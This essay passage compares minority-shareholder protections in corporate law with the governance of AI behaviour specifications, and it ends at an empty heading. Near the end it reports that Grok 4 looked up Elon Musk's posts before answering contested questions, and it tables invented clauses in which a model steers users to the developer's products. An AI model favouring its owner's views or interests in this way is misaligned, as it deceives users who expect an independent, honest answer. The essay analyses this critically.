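The High Court of Australia was much stricter in *Gambotto v WCP Ltd* (1995). DeMott's *Proprietary Norms in Corporate Law* sets out the facts and compares the ruling with American law. Industrial Equity owned 99.7% of WCP and wanted the remaining shares because full ownership would save tax. A shareholder meeting unanimously adopted an article that let anyone with 90% of the shares buy out the others at $1.80 each. An independent expert had valued the shares at $1.365, and the objectors, who had stayed away from the meeting, accepted this valuation as fair. Their 15,898 shares would have brought them about $28,600. The court ruled in favour of Mr Gambotto, who argued his own case.

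Most of the judges treated a share as property. Majority shareholders could use an amendment to take it only if the owner's remaining a shareholder would harm the company, for example because the owner was a competitor or because a regulation restricted foreign shareholders. A new commercial advantage was not enough, even at a generous price, and the majority shareholders had to prove that the taking was justified. Justice McHugh would have accepted a large tax saving as a good reason. He still ruled against the company, because it had not shown that it had treated the minority fairly and disclosed everything relevant.

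DeMott compares the shareholder in *Gambotto* to a landowner whose reasons for turning down a property developer nobody questions. In the United States, Industrial Equity would probably have merged WCP into another of its companies, leaving Gambotto with appraisal as the only remedy.

*Gambotto* therefore gave shareholders something close to a veto, which raised the old worry about holdouts. Saunders and Ramsay's *What do you do with a High Court decision you don't like* (2016) records the concern that the ruling would obstruct deals that benefited companies. Legislation then introduced rights to buy out minority shareholders at fair value, according to *Minority shareholders still on shaky ground*, published by the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD). Courts also limited the ruling. By October 2000, one New South Wales judge had applied it very narrowly in two decisions, according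 to AICD's *Fair and reasonable value to shareholders as a whole* (2000). Australia has therefore largely returned to protecting minority shareholders through compensation rather than a veto.

A user who dislikes a new default would also struggle to use the reasoning in *Gambotto*. Gambotto was defending shares he owned, and letting him keep them cost the other owners a tax saving. A default answer belongs to no particular user, and one user's veto over it would also decide what everyone else hears.

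### How a class vote works

A company can issue several classes of shares with different rights. Preference shares, for example, often give their owners a dividend before other shareholders. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, class rights typically concern votes, dividends and the return of capital when a company closes. If ordinary shareholders could abolish these rights by outvoting the preference shareholders, nobody would pay extra for them.

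In Britain, section 630 of the *Companies Act 2006* governs changes to the rights attached to a class of shares. The company must follow any procedure in its articles. If the articles have none, the change needs either the written consent of holders of three-quarters of the class by nominal value or a 75% vote at a separate meeting of the class. Changing the procedure itself also counts as changing the class's rights, so a majority cannot get around the rule by amending the procedure first.

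Section 633 adds a second safeguard. Holders of at least 15% of the class who did not agree to the change have 21 days to ask a court to cancel it. If they apply, the change has no effect until the court confirms it, and the court can refuse if the change would unfairly prejudice the class.

In a class of 100 shares where every share is voted, holders of 26 shares can block the change. Holders of 15 to 25 can't block it but can challenge it in court. This is a sensible compromise because a small group gets a hearing without the power to block the change until someone pays them. Sections 631 and 634 give the same protection to classes of members in companies without shares, where members are counted instead of shares. A company could therefore in principle create a protected class of members who have put in no money.

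### Preferred shares at DnaNudge

How well a class right protects investors depends on its drafting, as investors in the health technology company DnaNudge discovered. In 2021 the investment firm Ventura put about £40 million into the company, and a Japanese trust company added £2 million. Together they received a special class of shares, which made up about 13% of the total. If the company closed or somebody bought it, they would get their money back first, plus an annual return of 8% in some circumstances. They could also make the company buy back their shares if it did not list on a stock exchange by November 2023.

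By May 2022 DnaNudge was very short of cash. Under one article of its constitution, the special shares would turn into ordinary ones if a majority of all shareholders, counted together, gave notice. The ordinary shareholders had about 87% of the shares, so a group of them, including the founders, gave notice. But another article required the consent of more than 75% of the special class for any change to its rights.

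The trial judge held that the second article overrode the first, because otherwise the majority could destroy the special rights whenever it liked. In *DnaNudge v Ventura Capital* (2023), the Court of Appeal reached the same result but criticized part of his reasoning about the price Ventura had paid.

The trial judge also said that if he had misread the articles and they did allow the conversion, section 633 would not have protected the investors, because it was not unfair to hold them to their bargain. Similarly, a clause in a behavior specification that gave some group a right of consent would offer little protection if another clause let the developer reclassify the group or suspend the right.

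### Being hit harder does not earn a vote

In Delaware, section 242(b)(2) gives holders of a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would "alter or change the powers, preferences, or special rights" of their shares for the worse. They also vote separately on changes to the number of shares the class may contain or to their par value, a nominal sum per share. These rights apply even to shares that normally have no vote.

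Class A shareholders of Fox and Snap, whose shares normally carry no vote, went to court over how far this rule extends. In 2022 Delaware began to allow companies to shield their officers from paying damages for carelessness. Fox and Snap amended their charters to do so with the approval of the voting shareholders only. The Class A shareholders argued that every shareholder has three basic powers, to vote, to sell and to sue, and that the amendments had taken away part of their power to sue. The lower court judge thought the rule's wording gave this argument considerable support, but earlier decisions required him to rule against them.

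The Delaware Supreme Court agreed in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation* (2024) that the companies had not needed a class vote. The statute protects rights that the charter gives to a class and that distinguish it from other classes. The right to sue careless officers came with every share in the company, so it was not specific to Class A.

The most important of the older decisions was *Dickey Clay* (1942). The company had created more shares of a senior class, which would receive dividends before the common shares. Most of the common shares voted against the change, but the court refused to count their votes separately because the change put more shares ahead of them without altering their own legal rights.

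English judges had made the same distinction in 1946, in an earlier round of Greenhalgh's fight with the cinema company. The company split each ten-shilling share into five two-shilling shares, each with one vote. Greenhalgh already held two-shilling shares, so everyone else's votes multiplied by five and he lost his hold on the company. The court ruled that his rights had not changed, because he still had one vote per share.

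The court's rule lets a company tell from its charter which groups get a separate vote. If every group that suffered more than the others could demand one, almost any amendment would need several, and the company would have to predict who would suffer before it knew whom to ask. The rule can still seem harsh on Class A shareholders. They had no ordinary vote to remove a careless officer, so the right to sue probably mattered more to them than to shareholders who could vote.

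The same rule would exclude most of the people who object to a contested provision. If a developer changes its default answer on killing animals, all users keep the same formal right to receive the default or ask for something else. The bloc of 25 minds the change more, but it has lost no right of its own.

### When a company changes its purpose

The closest thing in company law to a vote on values is the procedure for becoming, or ceasing to be, a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose charter also names a public benefit. Variant, a venture fund that advises founders on such structures, explains in *AI Governance* that directors must weigh that benefit, and the people the company affects, against shareholders' returns. The company must also report to its shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Variant thinks the form does very little by itself to hold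 a company to its mission.

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. Converting an ordinary company to this form raised Manning's old objection about the horse and the cow, because its investors had bought into a business run for profit. Delaware at first gave these investors strong protection, then removed most of it.

| Rules from | Vote needed to become a public benefit corporation | Special appraisal right for dissenters |
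|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 90% of each class, including shares that normally had no vote | Yes |
| 2015 | Two-thirds of the shares entitled to vote | Yes, but generally not in publicly traded companies |
| 2020 | A majority of the shares entitled to vote | No |

In a company with 100 ordinary shares, the owners of 11 could block a conversion under the first rule. Blocking one took 34 shares under the second rule and takes 50 today. The law firm WSGR notes that the first rule gave even nonvoting classes a say. Holders of nonvoting shares lost their separate vote on the company's purpose in 2015.

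A charter amendment does not normally trigger an appraisal right, so the Delaware General Assembly had created this one specially. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2015 Amendments to the General Corporation Law of the State of Delaware* shows that it belonged only to shareholders of a company that was taking on a public benefit. An investor who cared only about profit could ask for cash when the company adopted a mission, but one who had joined because of the mission had no matching right if the company amended its charter to drop it.

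Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Amendments to the DGCL* (2015) reports that the 2015 law created the exception for traded shares and made it easier to stop being a public benefit corporation. Leaving the form still took a two-thirds vote until 2020. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) reports that the 2020 law lowered the requirement to a majority, both for becoming a public benefit corporation and for ceasing to be one.

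The reasons lawyers gave in 2020 had little to do with the dissenters. According to an article on JD Supra, appraisal appears to have deterred some companies from converting, because they might have had to pay cash to shareholders who objected. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware's Status* (2020) welcomes the change for making Delaware the friendliest state for such companies. States compete for companies' registrations, so this is a real motive. Requiring 90% approval in every class was also close to the unanimity rule that had caused so much trouble in the nineteenth century. But neither of the lawyers' reasons shows that a shareholder loses nothing when the company's purpose changes.

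The lower threshold also makes a mission easier to abandon. The AI company xAI adopted the form in Nevada in 2023. According to Variant, it had dropped the form by May 2024 through the same vote that elects the board.

A company can write a higher threshold into its own charter, but few do so to protect a mission. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all 19 public benefit corporations then trading on American markets. Only four required a supermajority to weaken the mission. Of the other 15, 13 required one to change other parts of the charter, so investors evidently know how to protect the clauses they care about.

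A locked clause can fail if its wording leaves out a way to change the constitution. The advertising company The Trade Desk had a two-thirds rule in its charter, but the rule did not explicitly cover moving the company's registration to another state, so a Delaware court let it move to Nevada by a simple majority. An AI developer that promised a supermajority vote on changes to its behavior specification would have to say whether the promise covered replacing the whole document or launching a new model under a different one.

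### A separate vote in China

China provides one of the few tests of what happens when minority shareholders suddenly gain a separate vote. In the early 2000s, most Chinese listed companies had two kinds of shares. The state and other founding owners held shares they could not trade on the exchange, which usually carried control, and the public held tradable shares. Controlling owners could approve the sale of new shares even when the deal was bad for public shareholders. In December 2004 the securities regulator required such offerings to win separate approval from a majority of the public shareholders who voted.

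In *Minority Shareholders' Control Rights and the Quality of Corporate Decisions in Weak Investor Protection Countries*, Chen, Ke and Yang (2013) compared proposals to sell new shares before and after the rule, and between companies with higher and lower mutual fund ownership. After the rule, managers at companies with higher fund ownership were less likely to propose offerings that would reduce the company's value. They also found weak evidence that public shareholders in these companies became more likely to vote such offerings down. The vote therefore seems to have worked mainly by deterring managers from making proposals they expected to lose.

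The comparison between companies matters because a simple before-and-after comparison might not separate the effect of the vote from the effects of other reforms in China at the time. In 2005 the government began to make the untradable shares tradable, which changed what controlling owners stood to gain from a high share price. But funds choose which companies to invest in, so companies with many fund investors may have had better managers to begin with, or managers who responded differently to the other reforms.

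If the result is right, a separate vote works only when voters have a reason to study the proposal. A mutual fund with a large holding can gain enough from an informed vote to justify a day spent on the documents, but a person with a few shares can't, and neither can a user voting on one clause of a long behavior specification. A class of users would probably need an organization to fill the mutual fund's role, such as a church, union or advocacy group that reads the proposals for its members.

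### Who draws the classes?

The Chinese regulator could say who was entitled to the separate vote because every share was already either tradable or not. The charters of Fox and Snap likewise identify the shares in Class A, but there is no comparable classification of people by their moral opinions.

Delaware's statutes for limited liability companies and limited partnerships, firms governed mostly by private agreement, used to give classes or groups of members a separate vote by default. Young Conaway's *Delaware Transactional & Corporate Law Update* (2017) explains that people were sometimes unsure whose approval a deal needed, even when the agreement had not created any groups. The state removed the default in 2015, so a group in such a firm now normally gets a separate vote only if the agreement says so.

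Disputes also arise among holders of identical shares. When a new company was to take over the brewer SABMiller in 2016, SABMiller asked an English court to call a meeting of all its ordinary shareholders except the two largest, which had already promised to accept the deal. Maitland Chambers' *In the Matter of SABMiller PLC* (2016) reports that the court saw no injustice to anyone in leaving those two out. In these cases, English courts generally sort shareholders by their legal rights rather than their private interests or opinions, which gives a judge something definite to examine.

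Suppose the developer in the 100-person example promises class votes. The default is wording 5, and somebody proposes replacing it with wording 1. The change needs a majority of the whole panel, which it has by 60 votes to 40, and a majority of every class.

| How the developer draws the classes | Votes for and against in each class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole panel is one class | 60–40 | Passes |
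| The bloc of 60; everyone else | 60–0; 0–40 | Fails |
| The bloc of 25; everyone else | 0–25; 60–15 | Fails |
| Half the bloc of 60 with the bloc of 25; the other half with the bloc of 15 | 30–25; 30–15 | Passes |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. The last arrangement gives each outvoted bloc a class vote that it is certain to lose. This need not look like a trick, because the two classes could be paying and nonpaying users, or residents of two countries.

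Defining a class as the people who object creates the opposite danger. If the default were wording 10 and somebody proposed wording 5, 75 people would support the change, but a class of the bloc of 25 could block it and keep everyone at the wording the other 75 like least.

The developer could instead let people choose their own class, perhaps by declaring that they object to killing animals. But then 26 members of the majority could make that declaration and outvote the 25 sincere objectors. An investor who wants to outvote a class of shareholders this way has to buy shares in that class first.

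Britain's 75% threshold would prevent this maneuver, because even if all 60 members of the majority joined the class, they would have only 71% of its votes. But when none of them have joined, the threshold also lets seven of the class's 25 members block a change that the other 18 accept.

The classes would also have to change with the subject. People who agree about animals may disagree about the tobacco company's business plan, so a panel with 20 questions could need 20 sets of classes. The developer would have to draw each set knowing roughly how the vote would go, so the minority's veto would depend on a decision made by the controller. The developer could avoid this by using a voting rule that lets any large enough group block a wording, without defining the groups in advance.

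## Duties of controlling shareholders, 1919 to 2026

A class vote gives the minority some power of its own. Judges have also restrained the controller directly by imposing a fiduciary duty, which forbids it to use its power to enrich itself at the expense of the people it decides for. The duty doesn't depend on anyone drawing classes in advance, but somebody has to bring a case, and a judge has to tell a selfish decision from one that the minority merely dislikes.

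### A railroad and a coal company

The Southern Pacific railroad controlled a smaller Texas line, the Houston and Texas Central. When a new company replaced the smaller line in a reorganization, Southern Pacific took the new stock and left out the line's other shareholders. In *Southern Pacific Co. v. Bogert* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court let the minority shareholders claim their proportionate share of the stock once they paid their part of the cost. Justice Brandeis accepted that the majority may run the company, but he wrote that a majority in control "occupies a fiduciary relation toward the minority". He applied this rule even though Southern Pacific had exercised its control through subsidiaries.

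*Pepper v. Litton* (1939) settled that a controlling shareholder who deals with the company must prove both good faith and the inherent fairness of the deal. Litton controlled the Dixie Splint Coal Company, which Pepper was suing for unpaid royalties. To reach its assets before Pepper could, Litton had the company acknowledge that it owed him years of back salary. After the company went bankrupt, the Court rejected his claim. Pepper was a creditor, so the controller's duty has occasionally protected people who owned no shares.

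### Sinclair's test

If every decision by a controller had to pass that scrutiny, judges would be running the company. In *Sinclair Oil Corp. v. Levien* (1971), the Delaware Supreme Court set out when it applies. Sinclair owned about 97% of Sinven, an oil company operating in Venezuela, and a minority shareholder objected to how Sinclair had run it.

One complaint concerned the $108 million in dividends that Sinven had paid over seven years, $38 million more than it earned, allegedly because Sinclair needed cash. The court let the dividends stand regardless of Sinclair's motive, because the minority had received its proportionate share of every payment.

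Another complaint concerned a contract under which Sinclair had Sinven sell its oil to a second Sinclair company. The buyer paid late and bought less than it had promised, but Sinven never enforced the contract. Sinclair therefore had the oil and the use of the money, and the minority got nothing in return. The court held that a controller must prove fairness when it receives something "to the exclusion of, and detriment to, the minority stockholders". Sinclair could not prove it and lost on this point.

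If a controller takes no such benefit, judges apply the business judgment rule. They presume that the directors acted honestly and on reasonable information, and overturn a decision only if it had no rational business purpose. Directors nearly always win under this rule, so a case often depends on whether the plaintiff can meet Sinclair's test.

### What entire fairness requires

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the same court explained what a controller has to prove. Signal owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the other shareholders in 1978 at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment. Paying $24 would have lowered Signal's expected return only from 15.7% to 15.5% and given the minority about $17 million more. Nobody showed the study to UOP's independent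 directors or to the minority shareholders, who approved the deal.

The court gave their approval no weight because they had voted without the most important fact. It defined entire fairness as a combined judgment about two things:

- **Fair dealing** covers when the deal came up, who proposed and structured it, how the parties negotiated, what they disclosed, and how the directors and shareholders approved it.
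- **Fair price** covers everything that bears on the value of the shares.

After the minority won, the case went back to the trial judge, who awarded $1 a share, less than the $3 in the study.

### The MFW route

A trial over entire fairness is slow and expensive, even for a controller who has behaved well. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide Corp.* (2014), usually called MFW, the Delaware Supreme Court offered controllers a way to avoid one:

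1. The controller promises, before anyone bargains over the price, that the deal will go ahead only if both an independent committee and the minority shareholders approve it.
2. The board appoints a committee of directors with no significant ties to the controller. The committee chooses its own advisers and can reject the deal for good.
3. The committee negotiates the price with care.
4. The company tells the minority shareholders everything important, and nobody threatens them.
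5. The holders of most of the minority's shares vote for the deal.

A court then applies the business judgment rule and usually dismisses a lawsuit. In MFW, Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of the target and first offered $24 a share. The committee met eight times and got the offer raised to $25, and holders of about 65% of the minority's shares approved.

The controller has to promise a minority vote before negotiating the price, because it could otherwise offer the vote in exchange for paying less. Suppose the controller has offered $25 and the committee asks for $27. The controller might offer a minority vote instead of the extra $2, and the minority would then be paying for its own protection.

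In this route, the committee and the vote complement each other. A small committee can study a deal and negotiate, which thousands of shareholders cannot do. But the committee's members sit on a board that the controller elects, while the shareholders who vote are not beholden to the controller.

### Minority approval in Israel and India

In 2011, Israel tightened its rules on what controlling shareholders could pay themselves and their relatives. Previously, this pay generally needed the support of one-third of the minority shares voted. The reform raised the threshold to a majority and required a new vote at least every three years. In *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling* (2020), Jesse Fried, Ehud Kamar and Yishay Yafeh used this change to test what a minority veto does.

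"The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling" found that a 2011 Israeli reform, which let minority shareholders veto the pay of controllers and their relatives, reduced that pay. Some controllers and relatives quit their jobs or worked for free, in circumstances suggesting that the minority would have rejected their pay. This is fairly strong evidence that the veto had an effect, since few people give up a salary voluntarily. But Israel also had mass protests over living costs in 2011 and passed a broader law on executive pay in 2012, so other pressures may have contributed. And a controller who gives up a salary can look for other ways to take money out of the company.

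India introduced a similar vote for large deals between a company and its controller or the controller's other businesses. Since 2014, the related parties have not been able to vote to approve such a deal. For listed companies, the rule initially covered deals worth more than 10% of annual turnover. Nan Li found in *Do Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Reduce Expropriation?* (2021) that the reform reduced deals of this kind. Some of the lost deals may have been good for the company, because a supplier that belongs to the controller may also be the cheapest one. A controller may also be able to split a large deal into pieces too small to need a vote.

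As in the Chinese study, minority approval seems to have much of its effect before anyone votes. But all three studies concern money that a controller might take from shareholders who all want more money.

### The case for leaving controllers alone

A controller may also want power for reasons unrelated to taking money. *Majority Control, Minority Protection and the Limits of Judicial Review* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2025) centers on idiosyncratic vision, a plan that an entrepreneur believes in but cannot persuade other people to value as highly. Concentrated ownership lets the entrepreneur carry out the plan, but it also makes self-dealing easier. Goshen and Hamdani want the law to allow for the vision while ensuring that the minority is treated fairly.

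Suppose a founder thinks that a 10-year project will triple the value of a company, and the other shareholders think it will fail. If they could replace the founder in the third year, the project would never be finished and might never be started. A court cannot settle the disagreement by checking the market price, because it reflects the opinion of the people who don't believe in the plan. Sinclair's test works well here because it lets the founder pursue the project, and a court steps in only if the founder sells the company overpriced supplies.

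The argument depends on the founder bearing much of the risk. A founder with 60 of 100 shares bears 60% of the loss if the plan fails, but a founder with two shares and most of the votes can pursue the same plan while bearing only 2%.

### Delaware retreats

The Delaware Supreme Court applied MFW more widely in its *Match Group* decision of April 2024, which concerned the dating company's separation from its controller, IAC. The court held that a controller who takes a special benefit from any deal, not only a buyout, needs both MFW protections to avoid entire fairness review. It also held that every member of the committee must be independent. Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the uncertainty such decisions caused among companies.

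The dispute over Elon Musk's pay at Tesla had already made the subject prominent. The Court of Chancery found that Musk had controlled the decision on his own pay, although he had only about 22% of the votes. It required the defendants to prove that the pay was entirely fair, and canceled it when they failed (Morris James, 2026). Tesla moved its registration to Texas. The Delaware Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025 because it found that canceling it was the wrong remedy, but by then Delaware had changed its law. Before the change, several prominent companies had left the state or were considering it, according to *Delaware Revamps Its General Corporation Law* (Bell, Bafus and colleagues).

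Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) in March 2025. It creates safe harbors, which are procedures that protect a deal from legal challenge if the company follows them.

| | After *Match* | After SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller buys out the other shareholders | Committee and minority vote | Committee and minority vote |
| Controller's other deals with the company | Committee and minority vote | Either one |
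| When the minority vote must become a condition | Before bargaining over the price | By the time shareholders vote |
| Votes needed from the minority | Most of the shares it holds | Most of the votes it casts |
| Who can be a controller with less than half of the votes | Anyone who in fact dominates the company or the decision | Only a holder of at least one-third who also has managerial power |

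Mirvis (2025), in *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders*, sets out the new definition of a controller, under which Musk's 22% stake would have been too small to qualify. Minority approval now requires a majority of the votes cast, whereas MFW required a majority of all minority shares. If the minority holds 40 shares and 24 of them are voted, 13 votes are now enough, compared with 21 under MFW.

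Under Delaware's revised DGCL § 144, a deal inside a safe harbor "may not be the subject of equitable relief", such as an order blocking it, and cannot lead to damages (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144*, 2026).

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged SB 21 soon after it passed. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that he was contesting a $117 million purchase of assets from the company's controller. He argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away part of the Court of Chancery's power and wiped out existing claims. SB 21 covered past deals as well as future ones, except where a lawsuit was already pending or completed by 17 February 2025. Several law professors, including Alon-Beck, An, Elson and colleagues (2025), supported his appeal in *Brief of Amici Curiae Corporate Law Academics in Support of Appellant*.

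The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026, including its bar on remedies and its retroactive rule (Cooley, *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). The court ruled on whether the legislature had the power to pass the law, not on whether it should have. Institutional investors, unions and academics broadly opposed the bill, according to Rudy's *Delaware Legislature Guts Legal Protections For Public Stockholders of Controlled Corporations* (2025). Rudy runs a legal practice that sues on behalf of shareholders, so SB 21 is bad for his business, but the investors had no such reason to object.

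A deal must still meet conditions to qualify for a safe harbor. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) describes a chief executive who kept leaking confidential information to his father's company while shareholders were told that he had been excluded from the process. The board knew about his conflict, and a majority of directors with no stake in the deal approved it, but the court faulted the board for failing to take protective steps.

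### How much stock it takes to complain

Texas has gone further by limiting who may sue. A May 2025 law lets a public company set a minimum stake, of up to 3%, that shareholders must hold to bring a derivative suit, meaning a suit on the company's behalf. Tesla chose 3%. Sautter and Baheti (2026), in *Delaware and Texas Are Moving Toward India on Shareholder Rights*, value that stake at roughly $42 billion. The median American family that owns stock directly has about $15,000 of it, so it would take 2.8 million such families to bring one suit.

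Texas also lets a company limit who can submit shareholder proposals. The company can require a shareholder to have held $1 million of stock or 3% of the voting shares, whichever is less, for six months, and to solicit the holders of 67% of the votes. The board can adopt this rule without shareholder approval. In September 2026, the federal securities regulator proposed repealing its own rule on shareholder proposals, which would leave the matter to states and companies.

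The website *Texas Corporate Law* describes the threshold for lawsuits as designed for coalitions of investors, shutting out suits that lawyers bring mainly for their fees. Such suits do exist, but Sautter and Baheti reply that small investors have no practical way to find one another, since brokers hold most of their shares and the company controls access to their names. A Texas company can also refuse to open its records to a shareholder who expects to sue it. Barzuza writes that Nevada has almost no judicial review of self-dealing left (*In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook*).

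A duty has little force if the people it protects can't sue to enforce it. Users of an AI model are in a worse position than Tesla's small shareholders, because a developer's fiduciary duties are to the company and its shareholders. A user could enforce a duty of loyalty only if the developer had promised one in a contract or a legislature had created one.

### Testing the safe harbor: MPower, Cloudflare and Meta

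MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, agreed to borrow from its largest lenders and shareholders on terms that would greatly reduce the other shareholders' stakes. Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit* reports that the deal gives control to two hedge funds. A Delaware Chancery judge permanently dismissed a suit challenging the deal because the safe harbor protected it. The company's public mission evidently did not give the other shareholders an extra claim to fairness.

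Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, produced the opposite result. Its founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, wanted to sell stock without losing control. To see how a plan of this type can work, suppose a company's founders own 10 of its 100 shares. Their shares carry 10 votes each and the others carry one, so the founders have 100 of 190 votes, or 53%. If they sell five shares, which then carry one vote each, they drop to 50 of 145 votes, or 34%. If the company instead gives every shareholder one new nonvoting share for each old share, the founders can sell all 10 of their new shares and keep 53% of the votes, although their stake in the company's value falls from 10% to 5%.

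All shareholders receive the same new shares, just as all received Sinven's dividends, but only the founders have control, so only they gain the ability to sell shares without losing it. A smaller stake also makes harmful deals more attractive to a controller, by the formula in the introduction. Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the founders could cut their stakes to as little as 2% and sell about $3.6 billion of the new shares. With a 2% stake, they would profit from a deal that cost Cloudflare $100 million if it brought them more than $2 million.

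Cloudflare defended the plan as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged, and a special committee had approved it. In the fall of 2026, the Court of Chancery still temporarily blocked the plan. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that the court did so because the shareholders had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee had acted to appease the founders.

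Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) criticized the ruling most harshly, in *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court*. They say Vice Chancellor Travis Laster found the directors independent and careful but denied them protection by stretching the statute's good-faith requirement. In earlier Delaware cases, they argue, bad faith meant intentional wrongdoing. They think Laster inferred a "controlled mindset", a phrase from a 2011 case, from weak evidence such as the chief executive's temper and the board's use of the messaging app Signal. In an earlier article, *Corporate boards' loss of faith in Delaware's elusive new 'good faith' contrivance*, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026) disclose that Cloudflare's committee had hired them to present their research on dual-class shares.

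Their point about predictability is good because a board can check whether a director has ties to the founders more easily than it can prove a state of mind. But if independence on paper were enough, even a committee that wanted only to please the founders would protect any deal. *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul’s blind spots* (Case Western Reserve University, 2026) reports that the law professor Anat Alon-Beck, who had also supported Rutledge's challenge, said the case could decide whether judges can still review deals that entrench founders. Cloudflare has appealed, and *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (Cedar News, 2026) reports that the appeal is on a fast track.

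Meta's new class of nonvoting shares, announced in October 2026, matters more directly for AI because whoever controls Meta's board can ultimately decide how its models behave. Mark Zuckerberg has 60.6% of the votes (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*). Meta could use the new shares to buy companies, recruit AI researchers or raise cash without reducing his control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta's new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). These are ordinary business purposes that could benefit every shareholder.

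Union pension funds and other shareholders sued that month, saying the plan would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of his own stock while securing his voting control. He could use the proceeds to pay a wealth tax, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). The court first scheduled a hearing for early January, shortly before the plan was to take effect on 19 January 2027 (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). By 19 November, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026) was reporting a trial in April instead.

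### Why Zuora's buyers still needed MFW

A ruling of 4 December 2026 shows why a controller may still choose the stricter MFW route even after SB 21. The investment firm Silver Lake had bought Zuora, a software company whose founder held about 37% of the votes and 6.5% of the equity. According to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court tosses stockholder challenge to Silver Lake's Zuora deal* (2026), the committee met 32 times over five months and approached 14 possible bidders. It accepted $10 a share, the highest offer it could act on. Holders of 58% of the unaffiliated shares then approved the deal.

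A shareholder, Meteora Capital, sued the founder and a director for breach of duty, and Silver Lake for helping them. The judge dismissed all the claims. He explained that the safe harbor gives the people who owe the duty "remedial immunity", so they do not have to pay, but they may still have breached it. Compliance with MFW removes the breach itself, so nobody, including Silver Lake, can be liable for assisting in one.

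Meteora also challenged the committee's chair, who had once invested $250,000 in a Silver Lake fund and had long served on the board with the founder. He had sold the investment before joining the committee. SB 21 creates a strong presumption that directors like him are independent, and the judge found that Meteora's allegations did not overcome it. An ordinary shareholder might still worry about such ties. The minority vote offers some protection against a committee that is too friendly to the controller, but under SB 21 a controller can skip that vote except in a buyout.

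### Clauses that serve the developer

Sinclair's test can be applied to each clause of a behavior specification by asking whether the developer gains something that users do not share, and whether users lose as a result. The four clauses below are invented.

| Clause | Developer's gain | Effect on users | Would the developer have to justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help anyone build a biological weapon | Less legal risk | They share in the safety | No |
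| Recommend the developer's own coding tool to anyone who asks which is best | More sales | They lose an honest comparison | Yes |
| Help journalists investigate any company except the developer | Better press | They lose help they would otherwise get | Yes |
| Answer religious questions briefly and blandly | Fewer scandals | Some lose a fuller answer, others are relieved | Unclear |

An advantage of the test is that it does not depend on motive. A developer's ban on help with weapons is acceptable even if its only purpose is to avoid lawsuits, just as Sinclair's need for cash did not make Sinven's dividends unfair.

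The two most prominent texts already rule out the most obvious abuses. OpenAI's Model Spec of late 2025 barred the model from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of its own. Claude's constitution lets the model consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise tells it to give Anthropic's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. These are good rules, but each developer judges its own compliance. Under entire fairness, the developer would bear the burden of proof and could meet it by publishing tests that compare the model's answers about the developer's products with its answers about a competitor's.

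### When Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions

Such tests are necessary because a model can favor its owner even when no published rule requires it to. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within days users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering a contested question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok displayed a search for Musk's posts on the subject. In a similar test by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, 54 of the 64 sources that Grok cited were about Musk.

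The reports described the searches accurately but did not show that anybody had ordered them. Willison found no such instruction in the text xAI gave the model, and he guessed that Grok had inferred it from information about who owned xAI. The behavior also varied when he changed the wording or repeated the question. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later, saying that when the model was asked what it thought, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company changed the instructions so that answers would not rest on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

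Sinclair's test fits this episode fairly well. Musk's opinions gained an audience that no user's opinions had, and users who wanted an independent answer lost it. Because the test depends on who benefits, a complaint could succeed without proof that Musk or his staff had planned anything. But the complaint would have to target the model's behavior, because a reader who checked only the written rules would have found nothing wrong.

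The benefit is also less definite than late payment for oil. Every developer's staff write their own moral views into a specification to some extent. If seeing one's opinion adopted counted as a private benefit, everyone on the 100-person panel would be self-dealing, and no disinterested voters would be left to approve anything. A narrower test would be whether the answer changes when the owner's opinion changes, without anyone having to edit the rules and defend the edit. Grok's answers could have changed this way overnight. A written default on killing animals stays the same until somebody rewrites it, so critics have a text they can challenge.

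### MFW for a behavior specification

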